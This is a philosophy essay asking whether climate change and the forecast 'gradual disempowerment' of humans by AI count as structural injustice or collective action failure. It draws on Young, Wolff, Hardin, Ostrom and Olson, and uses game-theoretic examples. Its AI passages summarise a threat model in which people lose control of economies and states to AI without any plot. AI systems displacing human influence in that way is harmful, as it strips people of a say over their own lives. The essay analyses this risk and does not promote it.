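# Is harm that falls on nearly everyone an injustice or a collective action failure?

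## Two readings of a harm that nearly everyone suffers

Some harms result from the ordinary actions of very many people, none of whom intends them, and eventually reach nearly everyone, including the people who caused them. Climate change is the most familiar example. People burn coal, oil and gas to heat houses, move goods and run factories, and the greenhouse gases they emit warm the planet, raise the sea and make severe weather worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* lists effects that include deaths from heatwaves and floods, failed crops, more disease, and the displacement of indigenous peoples from their homelands. Because carbon dioxide stays in the air for a long time, many of these effects will fall on people not yet born. They also tend to widen existing inequalities, though wealth protects people only partly. In the 2009 essay *The climate of history*,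 republished by Eurozine, the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty describes climate change as an unintended consequence of human actions and says there are "no lifeboats" for the rich, pointing to drought in Australia and fires in wealthy parts of California.

The second case is a forecast. Gradual disempowerment is a slow and possibly permanent loss of human influence over economies, states and culture as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human participation in them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen without a hostile machine or a plot, as firms, governments and individuals each hand work over to AI because doing so serves them at the time. For example, a government has much less reason to keep its citizens productive and reasonably content if its revenue comes from taxing AI profits rather than their labour. In the milder version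 of the forecast, people stay well off or grow richer but decide less and less. In the severe version, they struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy that no longer serves them. Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss to fall on humanity at large. In a footnote, they decline to argue whether the systems they study are ethical or just, so a reader can accept their forecast without deciding whether the outcome would be an injustice.

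### Harm, misfortune, wrong and injustice

A person suffers a harm when something sets back one of their interests, such as health, livelihood or a say in how they live, whether or not anyone is at fault. A misfortune is a harm for which nobody is answerable, as when lightning strikes a house. The owner may need help, and may even have a claim to it, but has nobody to resent. A wrong is a breach of what one party owes another, and it need not cause harm. A burglar who breaks in, finds nothing worth taking and leaves everything as it was has still wronged the householder. A shopkeeper whose customers leave for a better shop across the road has been harmed but not wronged.

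An injustice, finally, denies people something that is due to them. A person can do that, and so can a law, an institution or a whole way of sharing out benefits and burdens. But if an injustice is a kind of wrong, and every wrong needs a wrongdoer, then an arrangement that nobody designed cannot be unjust, however badly people fare under it. The philosopher David Estlund (2020) calls this the culprit problem and asks, "How can something be wrong without any culprits?" One possible answer is that a social structure can be wrong, and not merely bad, apart from anything individuals have done. Another is that calling a structure unjust always amounts to saying that individuals have done wrong.

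Moral philosophers often use dice to illustrate the difference between misfortune and injustice. Losing on an unlucky roll is a misfortune, while losing to loaded dice is an injustice. This test looks for somebody who broke a rule with bad intent, and the political theorist Judith Shklar argued in *The Faces of Injustice* (1990) that it works less well for earthquakes than for cheating. Yack (1991) reviews her book at length in *Injustice and the Victim's Voice*. Nobody causes an earthquake, but if less complacent officials could have prevented much of the suffering, its victims will say that they have suffered an injustice as well as a misfortune, and Shklar thought that they could be right. She called this passive injustice, the failure to prevent a wrong or a harm when one has the power and the opportunity to do so. How much suffering officials ought to prevent is hard to say, and the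 answer changes with what people know and can do. Shklar doubted that any fixed rule could separate the unjust from the unfortunate. People once attributed to nature, for example, limits that the powerful had imposed on women and racial minorities.

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young distinguishes injustice from bad luck by how the harm came about. Her *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003) tells the story of Sandy, a single mother with a steady job who must leave her apartment. Sandy finds little she can afford within reach of her work, so she spends her savings on a car to live further out, and then cannot pay the three months' rent that the new landlord wants as a deposit. She faces homelessness, although nobody has cheated her and one letting agent goes out of his way to help. Young denies that Sandy has merely had bad luck. A shortage of decent cheap housing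 is a predictable result of how markets, planning and finance normally work in an American city, and Young calls it an injustice because it is socially caused. Luck egalitarians do not accept this contrast with luck. They hold that people should not be worse off through no fault of their own, so they would say Sandy is owed compensation even if bad luck were the whole explanation.

Social causation alone cannot make a harm unjust, though, or every traffic jam would be an injustice. Drivers who each hope to get home sooner together cause gridlock that delays them all. In the opening chapter of Browne and McKeown's *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024), Jonathan Wolff uses this example, taken from Young's earlier work, to introduce a category between misfortune and injustice. He calls it structural harm, meaning harm caused by a social structure, the lasting pattern of rules, practices and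 positions that limits and enables what people can do. He thinks only some structural harms are unjust. His other example is smoke from household coal fires. Because someone might object that coal merchants profit from the smoke, he changes the fuel to fallen wood that people gather in the forest, so that nobody makes money from the harm. The change makes the example simpler but less like climate change, where a large industry sells the fuel. Wolff allows that structural harm without injustice may be rare.

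### The two readings and what hangs on them

On the first reading, climate change and gradual disempowerment are collective action failures. In a collective action failure, each party acts on its own incentives, and the outcome is worse for all of them than one they could have reached together. In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the biologist Garrett Hardin gives the classic example of herdsmen who share a pasture. Each adds cattle because he keeps the whole gain and bears only a fraction of the damage, and overgrazing ruins the pasture. The shared resource in climate change is the atmosphere, and for AI it would be human influence, which each firm or state gives up a little of to keep pace with its rivals.

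On the second reading, these harms are structural injustices. In Young's account, structural injustice exists when social processes threaten some groups with domination or deprivation while giving others power or wide opportunities. This reading focuses on social position, which is a person's place in the structure, such as tenant or landlord, with the powers, options and risks that come with it. For climate change, it starts from the differences between those who have profited from fossil fuels and those who have little protection against the heat. For AI, it would start from who owns the systems and who can be replaced by them.

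The choice between the two readings affects whether the victims have a complaint against anyone. In a pure collective action failure, every victim has also contributed, and has done only what the others did. The herdsmen can regret the lost pasture, but none of them can resent a neighbour for adding cattle without inviting the same reproach. (Once they have an agreement, a free rider, who enjoys the shared good while leaving the burden to others, wrongs the rest.) If the harm is an injustice, some of its victims can protest that others did it to them, or at least that others uphold it at their expense. Yack explains that a community attends to a cry of injustice in a way that it does not attend to a report of suffering, and that people without power often have little else with which to get a hearing. That is a reason to be careful about withholding the word, but it does not show that the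 word applies. Wolff warns that talk of structural injustice can be a form of intellectual laziness or a counsel of despair.

The choice of reading also affects who owes what. Parties to a collective action failure owe their share of whatever joint solution they can agree on. A rich country might pay a poor one to take part, but only as an inducement whose size depends on bargaining. On the injustice reading, the same payment could be a debt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many would argue that if others fail to cut emissions and to help people adapt, those whom climate change deprives of the kind of life they are entitled to can claim compensation. The injustice reading does not require identifying culprits. Young distinguishes liability, which ties a harm to the agents who caused it, from a political responsibility that people bear because they take part in the processes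 that produce the harm. What they should do depends on their connection to the injustice, their power, their privilege and their interest in change. Wolff would extend some responsibility of this kind to structural harms that are not injustices. The herdsmen, too, would then have to do something about the pasture, so the two readings differ less in practice.

The two readings differ most in their remedies. Hardin's is "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", by which he means taxes, parking meters and other rules that the people affected impose on themselves. Peter Levine, in *what if climate change isn't a tragedy of the commons?*, likewise gives a top-down rule as one classic solution to such dilemmas. A binding agreement of this kind leaves the parties' relative standing largely unchanged, and Hardin accepted that. He thought private property with inheritance was unjust but defended it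 because "Injustice is preferable to total ruin." People who read the harm as structural injustice see that bargain as part of the problem and want to change who holds power. The journalist Wen Stephenson, introducing a conversation with Andreas Malm and Thea Riofrancos in *What Justice on a Burning Planet?* (2026), concluded that nothing less than revolution "in some form" would now do. One can doubt the commons picture of climate politics without calling for revolution. *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, by the political scientists Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), finds the evidence for that picture weak and argues that conflict over who wins and who loses explains more. If that is right, a treaty against free riding would not address the main obstacle.

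Proposals for AI already include both kinds of remedy. Kulveit and colleagues call for international coordination, because if one country gives up the economic benefits of AI on its own, the strongest economies may end up in states whose people have the least influence. They also propose progressive taxes on AI revenue and stronger democratic processes. International coordination fits a collective action failure well. The other two proposals would suit the view that power is in the wrong hands, although Kulveit and colleagues recommend them to preserve human influence in general.

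### The no-advantage argument

There is a short argument for the first reading that, if it works, disposes of the second without any inquiry into emissions or AI companies. It can be called the no-advantage argument:

1. Structural injustice requires that some social positions have an advantage over others.
2. A harm that falls on nearly everyone advantages no one.
3. So a harm that falls on nearly everyone is not structural injustice.
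4. If nobody intends such a harm, many people produce it jointly and they could avoid it by agreement, then it is a collective action failure and nothing more.

This argument is a reconstruction from parts that appear separately, not a quotation from any one author. Each premise will need testing in the following sections.

Premise 1 is the advantage condition, the claim that a structure is unjust only if it puts some people in a better position than others. Young's definition supports this condition by describing processes that threaten some people while giving others power or opportunities. Wolff finds it unclear whether Young meant a strict definition or only a sufficient condition. He prefers the second reading, under which a structure with no advantaged group might still be unjust.

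Chakrabarty's remark about lifeboats comes close to premise 2, but in the same Eurozine passage he grants that some people will gain for a time at the expense of others. Malm and Hornborg (2014), in *The geology of mankind?*, go further. They deny that humankind in general created the fossil economy or keeps it going, and they treat inequalities among people as part of the ecological crisis itself. Another difficulty is that "advantage" compares one position with another in premise 1, but in premise 2 it seems to compare how people fare with how they would have fared without the harm. A landlord whose city floods is worse off than before the flood and may still be far better placed than the tenants. Step 3 follows only if "advantage" has the same sense in both premises.

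Premise 4 depends mostly on its last three words. An outcome can be a collective action failure and have other moral properties too, and step 3, even if sound, rules out only one sort of injustice. Some philosophers hold that climate change is unjust because it violates human rights to life, health, food and water, which it could do even if no one gained from it. Shklar's passive injustice is another candidate. Premise 4 applies only to harms that people could have avoided, and Shklar usually looks for injustice in harms that people could have prevented but did not. A defender of the argument would have to reply that Shklar's negligent officials had a different kind of power, because nobody alone has the power to prevent a harm like this one, and that power exists only if millions of people agree.

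## What makes something a collective action failure

A bad result that people produce together is a collective action failure only if three conditions hold. First, each party does better by not cooperating, or at least better than it would by being the only one to cooperate. Cooperating here means doing one's part in the joint solution, for example by keeping fewer cattle on a shared pasture. Second, when everyone acts on that incentive, everyone loses. Third, another outcome is available that would be better for every party.

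Small changes to Garrett Hardin's story of the overgrazed pasture show what these conditions exclude. If the herdsmen overgraze only because nobody has noticed the grass thinning, they lack information, and there may be nothing wrong with their incentives. If one of them also sells hay and earns more from the shortage than he loses in cattle, not everyone loses. If a drought will kill the grass however few animals they keep, no better outcome is available to them, and the loss of the pasture is a misfortune.

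The requirement that everyone could do better is demanding. In the blog post *Hobbes's difficult idea*, the philosopher Joseph Heath complains that social critics tend to blame ignorance or ideology when a bad outcome persists, although people can understand the outcome and still each have reason to carry on. His main example is climate change. A reader objected that many environmental problems have winners. The reply, apparently Heath's own, granted that cooperation may benefit some parties more than others, and that if it leaves someone worse off, there is at least an apparent problem with calling the situation a collective action problem. He gets round this by asking what the parties would have agreed to if they had been able to bargain. If a factory's smoke costs its neighbours more than clean furnaces would cost the factory, the neighbours could pay it to change and everyone would gain.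 But this stretches the idea a long way, because it would make almost any wasteful harm a collective action failure, including one that a single polluter does to a whole town, even if nobody ever pays anybody. The label is more informative if it applies only when the parties could in fact reach the better outcome, including any payments it depends on.

### Enforcement and trust

Two kinds of situation meet the three conditions, and they call for different remedies. Suppose two herders, A and B, each decide whether to restrain themselves. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

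| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A does not | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

| Assurance problem | B restrains | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A does not | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two prisoners whom a prosecutor questions separately. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does. In the table, if B restrains, A gets 5 by not restraining and 4 by restraining. If B does not restrain, A gets 2 by not restraining and 0 by restraining. A therefore does better by not restraining in either case, and so does B, so they end up with 2 each when they could have had 4 each. Promises do not help, because if A believes B's promise, A can get 5 by breaking his own. Something such as a fine has to change the payoffs, and somebody has to enforce it.

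The assurance problem differs in one number: a herder who exploits the other's restraint gets 3 instead of 5. A now does best by matching B's choice. Neither wants to take advantage of the other, but both may still end up with 2, because a herder who restrains alone gets nothing. A should restrain only if he thinks the chance that B will restrain is more than two in three. The herders lack trust, which a believable promise or a visible first step may be enough to create.

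Enforcement can fail when the authority misses offenders or punishes innocent people. In *Reflections on the commons*, the opening chapter of *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) models Hardin's pasture as a prisoner's dilemma. Two herders earn 10 each if both limit their herds and nothing if neither does, while one who overgrazes alone earns 11 and leaves the other with −1. She then adds an authority that fines overgrazers 2. Overgrazing now earns 9 instead of 11 if the other herder shows restraint, and −2 instead of 0 if the other overgrazes, so both limit their herds. But this assumes that the authority knows how much grazing the meadow can bear, sees everything, never fines the wrong person and costs nothing to run. If it makes mistakes, the fine works in her example only if an overgrazer's chance of being fined is more than 50 percentage points higher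 than an innocent herder's. If the authority fined 70% of overgrazers and 25% of innocent herders, both herders would still overgraze.

Weak enforcement can still be useful when the herders trust each other somewhat. In the prisoner's dilemma table, a guaranteed fine of 1.5 would cut the payoff for exploiting the other herder from 5 to 3.5, and the payoff when neither restrains himself from 2 to 0.5. That would turn the situation into an assurance problem, in which each herder will restrain himself if he thinks it more likely than not that the other will.

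### Ten users of one resource

Most of the harms at issue have many more than two parties. Suppose that ten people share a resource. Using it brings the user 3 and costs all ten of them, the user included, 1 each. Someone who uses it therefore gains 3, bears 1 of the damage herself, and comes out 2 ahead of where she would have been. That holds whatever the other nine do:

| How many of the other nine use it | Her result if she restrains | Her result if she uses it |
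|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +2 |
| Four | −4 | −2 |
| All nine | −9 | −7 |

Every other user has the same reason to go ahead. When all ten do, each gains 3 and suffers 10, ending at −7. If all ten had held back, each would have ended at 0. The example meets all three conditions: each user benefits from their own use, everyone loses when everyone uses, and everyone would be better off if all held back.

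This is a numerical example of Hardin's tragedy of the commons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* treats collective action in general as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Its example is clean air, which a person can enjoy while leaving it to others to avoid polluting.

One person cannot solve the problem by holding back alone. She would end at −9 instead of −7, while the other nine would end at −6, which is why Hardin distrusted appeals to conscience. If four of the ten bind themselves to hold back, only six uses take place, and each of the four ends at −6 instead of −7. The six who continue end at −3, so they gain more from the agreement than those who keep it. A partial agreement can therefore be worth making, but everyone would prefer to leave it to others.

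A teacher who commented on Heath's post once tried something similar on a class of about 80 students. Each could add either 5% to their own grade or 1% to everyone's. If all had chosen the second option, every grade would have risen by about 80%. Only three did, before the teacher revealed that no grades would change. Another commenter presented the classic prisoner's dilemma to a class of 80 as a story, and only two students said they would defect. Neither exercise was a controlled experiment, but they suggest that people's answers to a hypothetical dilemma are a poor guide to what they would do with something to lose.

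People do not have to be selfish to produce a collective action failure, so the term does not imply that anyone is greedy. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating if everyone achieves the aims it gives them less well when all successfully follow it than when nobody does. The theory that each person should do what is best for himself has this defect in the ten-user example. Parfit did not think this refuted the theory, because it is about what is rational for one person, and each of the ten does better by using the resource. But ordinary morality can have the same defect. If the ten are parents who each use the resource for the sake of their own children, as most people think parents should, and the payoffs measure how the children fare, every child ends at −7. Parfit took this more seriously, because a morality is meant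 for everyone to follow together, and he concluded that ordinary morality needs revision in such cases.

### Group size

The number of parties matters, though scholars disagree about how much. In *collective action*, a dictionary entry that restates the theory of his 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (2008) gives the example of farmers who would all gain from a tariff on imported crops. A farmer who pays dues to a lobby for the tariff gains no more from it than one who does not, and his dues will almost certainly not decide whether it passes. A member who acts for the common good gets a tenth of the benefit in a group of ten identical members, but only a millionth in a group of a million. Two large firms will watch each other and bargain, but in a very large group nobody's decision noticeably affects anyone else's, so there is nothing to bargain over.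 Olson concluded in his book that, unless a group is quite small or there is coercion or some special device, "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests". According to Ostrom, this became known as the zero contribution thesis.

Suppose that in the ten-user example each use still brings the user 3 and does 10 of damage in total, but the number of people who share the damage varies. With two users, each bears 5 of the damage from his own use, and with three, about 3.3, so no one has a reason to go ahead. With four, the share falls to 2.5, and each user gains by going ahead even though the total damage exceeds the benefit. This works only for damage that people divide between them. Where everyone suffers in full, as with smoke that all of them breathe, each use still does 1 of damage to the user, whether there are ten people or ten million.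 The temptation is then the same in a large group as in a small one, although the total damage is far greater.

Large groups may not fail as reliably as Olson expected. The sociologist Pamela Oliver, writing on the paradox of group size, points out that larger groups have more resources and more potential contributors, and that empirical research had not borne out the pessimism about them. *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* reports experiments with groups of up to 100 people, large enough that one person's contribution made almost no difference. The large groups provided a shared good as well as small ones did. However, a laboratory group of 100 is far smaller than a country's population, and its members have less at stake. Ostrom adds that Olson was less pessimistic than many who cite him. He left open what medium-sized groups would do, and he defined those groups by how noticeable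 each member's actions are rather than by the number of members.

Large groups that organise usually rely on what Olson calls selective incentives, rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person has contributed. A trade union may make membership a condition of employment, and doctors' associations offer their members referrals and insurance. People who are already well placed can arrange such incentives more easily. The unemployed cannot make membership a condition of having a job, and they have no shared workplace to picket. Olson infers that collective action tends to favour the established. If so, established groups have an advantage in escaping collective action failures.

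### Users who make their own rules

Hardin thought that commons would end in ruin unless the state or private owners took control of them. Ostrom objected that this mistakes a feature of the model for a fact about the world. The prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma cannot change their situation because they are in jail, but people who share a pasture can talk to one another and make rules. She collected cases in which users had done so, some for centuries.

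One of them is Törbel, a village of about 600 people in the Swiss canton of Valais, which the anthropologist Robert Netting studied in the 1970s. The villagers own their grain plots, gardens and hay meadows privately, but they hold the high summer pastures, the forests and the irrigation channels in common. On 1 February 1483 they signed articles that set up an association to regulate the pastures, forests and waste land. The articles barred outsiders from the commons, even those who bought land in the village. Under a rule of 1517, no citizen could send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed during the winter.

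This winter-feeding rule discouraged overgrazing by tying each family's use of the shared grass to the hay it had at home, so nobody could buy extra cows in spring, fatten them there and sell them in autumn. Checking took almost no extra work, because herdsmen looked after all the cows together and counted them on arrival to work out each family's share of the cheese. A local official fined those who exceeded their quota and kept half of the fine, which gave him a reason to check. Families also owed labour on the paths and pastures, usually in proportion to their cattle. The villagers voted on the statutes, and cattle owners met every year to choose officials. Ostrom reports that the land stayed productive for centuries.

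Fishermen at Alanya, on the Turkish coast, found a different solution in the 1970s after fights over the best spots. They listed the usable sites, spaced so that one boat's nets would not block another's fish, and drew lots for them each September. Each boat moved one site east every day until January, and one site west every day after that. The fish migrated in the opposite direction in each period, so every crew had an equal chance at them. The rotation needed no inspectors, because a fisherman whose turn it was at a good site would arrive early and find any intruder. According to SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery* (2025), crews left over after the draw got blanks and waited for their turn. The agreement was not legally binding, and there are no later data on whether it has lasted. Kaivanto (2018) uses game theory to show that such a lottery can hold up among purely self-interested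 fishermen, since each does best by going where the draw sends him so long as the others do. The Alanya fishermen could therefore stop fighting by changing the rules, without having to become better people.

Ostrom did not claim that users always succeed, and her cases have features that many other shared resources lack. Törbel is small, its people expect to go on living beside one another, and everyone can see the cows. They were also fairly equal. Netting found no resident aristocracy there for at least seven centuries and no recognisable group of landless workers, according to Swissinfo's *The Swiss mountain village that inspired a Nobel Prize and digital governance*. In *Ostrom’s legacy of robustness and the ‘Swiss commons lab’*, Haller, Gerber and colleagues fault Ostrom for neglecting the struggles that produced such rules, including those over who was included and who was excluded.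 They also argue that the Swiss commons could no longer survive without state subsidies. Ostrom's evidence refutes the claim that ruin is inevitable without an outside authority or private ownership, but it is a much weaker guide to what millions of strangers with very different amounts of power can manage.

### What the reading implies morally

In a pure case, the parties are all in the same position. Each of the ten users gains 3, imposes 9 of harm on the others and suffers 9 from them. Every victim is also a contributor, and no one ends up better off than anyone else. They may still have done something wrong, since someone who gains 3 by imposing 9 of harm on other people may well owe them an apology. But all ten would owe one another the same apology, and no one could demand compensation without owing as much in return. They also want the same thing, because an agreement to stop would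 take each of them from −7 to 0. The natural response is therefore to negotiate an agreement and look for ways to keep everyone to it.

Even among ten identical users, though, more than one agreement would be better for all of them than −7. If nine stop and one carries on, he ends at +2 and the others at −1 each, so all ten gain. A user who owned the only road to the resource, for example, might insist on those terms. The definition of a collective action failure gives no reason to prefer the equal agreement, because the user who carries on would lose by moving to it. Choosing between the two agreements requires a view about fairness, which the definition does not provide.

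Unequal power can prevent parties from reaching an agreement. Ostrom notes that powerful people who gain from the present situation while others lose may block changes to the rules. By the strict definition, the situation is then not a collective action failure for the whole group, because some members gain, though it may still be one among the losers. The difficulty is similar but milder when users gain different amounts or suffer different shares of the damage, since they may all still lose overall, though very unequally.

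The reading also leaves out people who suffer the harm but have no part in causing it. Suppose each use in the example instead takes only 0.2 from each of the ten users, but takes 5 from a farmer downstream. If all ten go ahead, each gains 3 and loses 2, ending at +1, while the farmer loses 50. Among themselves, the ten have a profitable arrangement and no collective action failure. If the farmer counts as a party, there is a failure, because everyone could be better off if he paid the ten a total of between 10 and 50 to stop. But he would then be paying people not to harm him. Whether a harm looks like a failure of cooperation or like something one group does to another can therefore depend on whom the analyst counts as a player. The outsiders whom the Törbel articles kept off the pasture were likewise not parties to the agreement, however well it served the villagers.

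Finally, some people have an interest in the outcome but cannot bargain over it. Ostrom mentions users who have no way to communicate or build trust, and others whose governments do not let them change their own rules. Small children and people not yet born cannot make agreements either. Those not yet born will live with the results of today's choices but have nothing to offer in return for restraint.

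## Whether structural injustice requires that some people are better placed

Premise 1 of the no-advantage argument, the advantage condition, rests mainly on a sentence in which Iris Marion Young mentions an advantaged group. Philosophers disagree about whether structural injustice requires such a group, and Young did not always mention one.

### Sandy and the structure around her

Young's 2003 lecture describes how Sandy, the single mother in her example, comes to face homelessness because she cannot pay a deposit. A developer has bought the city-centre building where Sandy rents and plans to turn it into condominiums. She works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall and already spends more than three hours a day on buses, so she looks for a home nearer work. Most homes around the mall are family houses, and the few apartments are very expensive. She applies for a housing subsidy and learns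 that the wait is about two years. After two months she settles for a one-bedroom apartment 45 minutes' drive from work, where her two children would share the bedroom and she would sleep on a fold-out bed. She cannot pay the deposit for this apartment, and landlords there typically ask for as much.

Young grants that Sandy might have been wiser to gain more skills before having children. According to the review essay *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, such facts matter little to whether her situation is unjust, which depends on whether anyone should be in such a vulnerable position. Others question the claim that no one wronged Sandy. The legal scholar Virginia Mantouvalou, writing in Browne and McKeown's collection, objects that Young finds no fault with the state, although particular laws can make people easier to exploit.

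Young describes four aspects of the structure that traps Sandy. First, people experience it as an objective constraint. Sandy cannot change the rents, or the roads and rail lines that planners laid down years ago. Second, it consists of related positions, so a tenant faces landlords, developers and zoning officials who have options that the tenant lacks. Third, it exists only in what people do. Sandy prefers the suburbs partly because people in general think them more comfortable. As families act on that opinion, the suburbs gain better schools and shops while some city neighbourhoods lose people and money, which makes the opinion truer. Fourth, the combined result of people's actions is often one that nobody intended.

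Maeve McKeown, a political theorist and co-editor of the same collection, rejects the claim that structures exist only in action. A landlord has the power to evict a tenant because property law, courts and police back him, and he has this power before he or the tenant does anything. If McKeown is right, a person can be better placed than another without having done anything to gain that position.

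Young borrows Jean-Paul Sartre's term "counter-finalities" for unintended results that run against what people were trying to achieve. Traffic gridlock is a clear case, but Young also applies the term to housing. Presumably nobody intends for many people in a city to have to skimp on food and dental care to pay the rent. Yet the housing shortage seems unjust, unlike a traffic jam. One obvious difference is that every driver in the jam is stuck, whereas many people in Sandy's city are comfortably housed.

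### What Young's definition requires

The usual definition of structural injustice comes from Young's posthumous *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). It has two halves, one about people under threat and the other about people who are doing well. Stephanie Collins quotes it in full in *Rage Against the Machine* while answering Estlund's doubts about whether people can rightly resent a structure.

The threatened people must be a large group, so one family's bad luck is not enough. They must face a threat, so Sandy can suffer structural injustice even if a friend lends her the deposit at the last minute. The threat must come from social processes rather than a particular culprit or a single repressive law. It must also be a threat of domination or deprivation. Domination is being subject to a power that can interfere with one's life and that one cannot check. Deprivation, in Young's sense, is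 losing the means to develop and exercise one's capacities, as Sandy might if she had to raise two children in a shelter.

The other half begins "at the same time that these processes enable others to dominate", and then adds that the processes may instead give others a wide range of opportunities to develop and exercise their capacities. The same processes that threaten Sandy must therefore leave an advantaged group in a strong position. But the wording does not require that these people took anything from her, gained as much as she lost, or wanted her to lose it. Nor does it require that they are better off than they would be without the structure.

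Young reached this wording in stages. In her 2003 lecture, she described structural injustices as harms that come to people through processes in which many participate. That wording mentions no advantaged group, although elsewhere in the lecture she described institutions that constrain some people while enabling others. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young 2005) added that the processes enable others to dominate or give them "access to an abundance of resources". By 2011, Young had replaced the abundance of resources with a wide range of opportunities. This condition is easier to meet, because a person can have good opportunities without being rich.

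The 2005 essay also explains why Young would want such a clause. All social structures constrain people, including fair ones, so constraint alone cannot be the injustice. For Young, the injustice lies in how a structure constrains and enables people, and in how this affects their opportunities. This makes it natural to compare people's positions, but it does not show that a comparison is always necessary, because a structure could constrain everyone far too much.

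Later writers treat the clause differently. *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice* stops quoting the definition just before the advantaged group appears, and its account of Sandy's case doesn't include one. The Blog of the APA's *State-Mediated Structural Injustice* (2025) says that no one should face such housing insecurity, "particularly" in an affluent society where others benefit from the practices that led to it. On that view, the benefit to others makes the injustice worse, but Sandy would have a complaint without it. In Browne and McKeown's collection, however, Jade Schiff makes the contrast between groups part of the idea itself. On her account, an unjust structure prevents some people from using their abilities while making it possible for others to use theirs.

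### Wolff's looser reading

Jonathan Wolff's chapter in the same collection is the most careful discussion of whether the clause is necessary. He starts from structural harms that are not unjust, such as gridlock and the smoke from wood that people gather and burn at home. He includes smoke because it can be a lasting problem, unlike a traffic jam, which soon clears. In another example, millions of people start to shop online, and hundreds or thousands of businesses lose trade. It is debatable whether their owners have suffered an injustice, especially those who still make a decent profit.

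For Wolff, a structural injustice has four elements: a social structure, a mechanism that keeps it in place, a significant harm or risk of harm to a group, and a reason to regard the harm as an injustice. The household smoke has the first three but lacks the fourth. He suggests several possible reasons. The harm might fall on a group that is already disadvantaged. It might upset plans people had good reason to make, as when families move to an area for its bus service, which then stops at short notice. Or it might be grossly disproportionate, as when a small and otherwise sensible change to the tax code puts small companies out of business.

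Wolff points out that all of these could be unjust even if nobody benefited. This is a good argument against requiring a beneficiary, but a weaker one against requiring that some people be better placed, because two of the three reasons depend on comparing people. A group can be disadvantaged only in relation to others, and a burden can be disproportionate only if it falls more lightly on others. The broken promise of a bus service needs no such comparison, because the town could break its promise to all its residents at once and they would all have the same complaint.

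Wolff prefers to read Young's sentence as a sufficient condition for structural injustice rather than a strict definition. On this reading, structural injustice exists whenever both halves of the sentence hold, but it may also exist in other cases.

His best reason is that domination may require a dominator, at least in the standard case, but deprivation doesn't require anyone to be better placed. If a country ran its schools so badly that no child learned much, every child would lack the means to develop their capacities, even though no other child had more.

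Wolff also thinks that the strict reading makes structural injustice look zero-sum and so excludes processes that make everyone better or worse off together. This objection seems to overstate what Young requires, since others can have a wide range of opportunities even while the total shrinks. Wolff himself says that gains and losses need not match, and gives the example of a thief who steals something of great sentimental value and sells it for very little.

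Another reason concerns the puzzle that made Sandy's case interesting, which is how there can be an injustice that nobody in particular has to answer for. Wolff says the puzzle goes away if someone benefits from another person's deprivation, because the beneficiary then has an obvious duty to make recompense. But it may not go away entirely.

Young's lecture mentions well-off people who buy renovated condominiums in the city centre. They may know that such purchases help displace tenants like Sandy, but nobody can say that any one purchase made her landlord sell. If a buyer has gained a little from a process that harms thousands of tenants, it is not obvious what the buyer owes, if anything, or to which tenants.

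The strict reading also implies that people who remain wealthy or powerful can never suffer structural injustice, however much they lose. Wolff finds this acceptable as long as they can suffer other kinds of injustice. He would make severe vulnerability the central issue for Young, whether or not anyone gains from it.

### Whether Sandy's case needs a beneficiary

In *"Structural Injustice" as an analytical tool* (2021), the philosopher Kirun Sankaran surveys Young's account and considers how useful it is for analysis. Sankaran has argued that the account, and Sandy's case in particular, does not depend on anyone benefiting from the processes that harm her. This fits the approach of Sankaran's *Structural Injustice and the Tyranny of the Scales* (2021), which argues that judging individual agents and actions misses morally important features of society that arise only at a large scale. The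 paper uses historical examples in which people had similar motives but different institutions led to morally different outcomes.

A defender of the advantage condition can reply that benefits may be indirect and unintended. McKeown observes that landlords do not profit from homelessness as such, but they do profit from high rents, which price poor people out of the market. The same housing shortage may raise the value of a house that a family bought years ago, and the family may use the money to send a child to university without ever having heard of anyone like Sandy. Young gives this reply some support. On the page of her 2011 book that contains the definition, she says that some people's options are unfairly constrained "while others derive significant benefits".

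The reply shows that beneficiaries are easy to overlook and probably common, but not that Sandy's complaint depends on them. Suppose the developer goes bankrupt halfway through the conversion, the buyers find they have overpaid, and the landlord who wants the deposit is behind on his own mortgage. None of them has gained, but Sandy is just as close to homelessness, and it would be strange if she no longer had a complaint because nobody had profited.

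However, the altered story still has better-placed people in it, because the buyers have lost money but kept their homes. To remove this difference too, one would have to imagine a city where every household, including the developer's, was one missed payment away from eviction. Some people would probably call that city unjust because nobody should have to live like that, however their neighbours fare, while others would call it poor or badly run but not unjust. Sandy's case therefore supports Sankaran's claim about benefit, but it cannot settle whether an injustice requires some people to be better placed, because Young's story always has securely housed people in the background.

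### Definitions with and without an advantaged group

The philosopher Sally Haslanger defines structural injustice without mentioning an advantaged group. *Systemic and Structural Injustice* (2022) holds that some structures are problematic in themselves, while others produce injustice only in combination with others. As Collins quotes her, structural injustice occurs when the practices that make up a structure distort people's understanding of what is valuable, or organise people in ways that are unjust, harmful or wrong. Her examples of such ways of organising people are an unjust distribution of resources and a violation of democratic equality.

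Either half of this definition could apply to a harm that everyone shares. If everyone in a society learned to admire long working hours and to neglect their health and their children, these practices would distort people's values even if no one came out ahead. But the definition is only of limited help against premise 1. Calling a structure unjust when it organises people unjustly doesn't explain what makes the organisation unjust, and a defender of the advantage condition could answer that the injustice is always an unfair difference between positions. If harm alone is enough, gridlock becomes a structural injustice, and Wolff's distinction between structural harm and structural injustice disappears.

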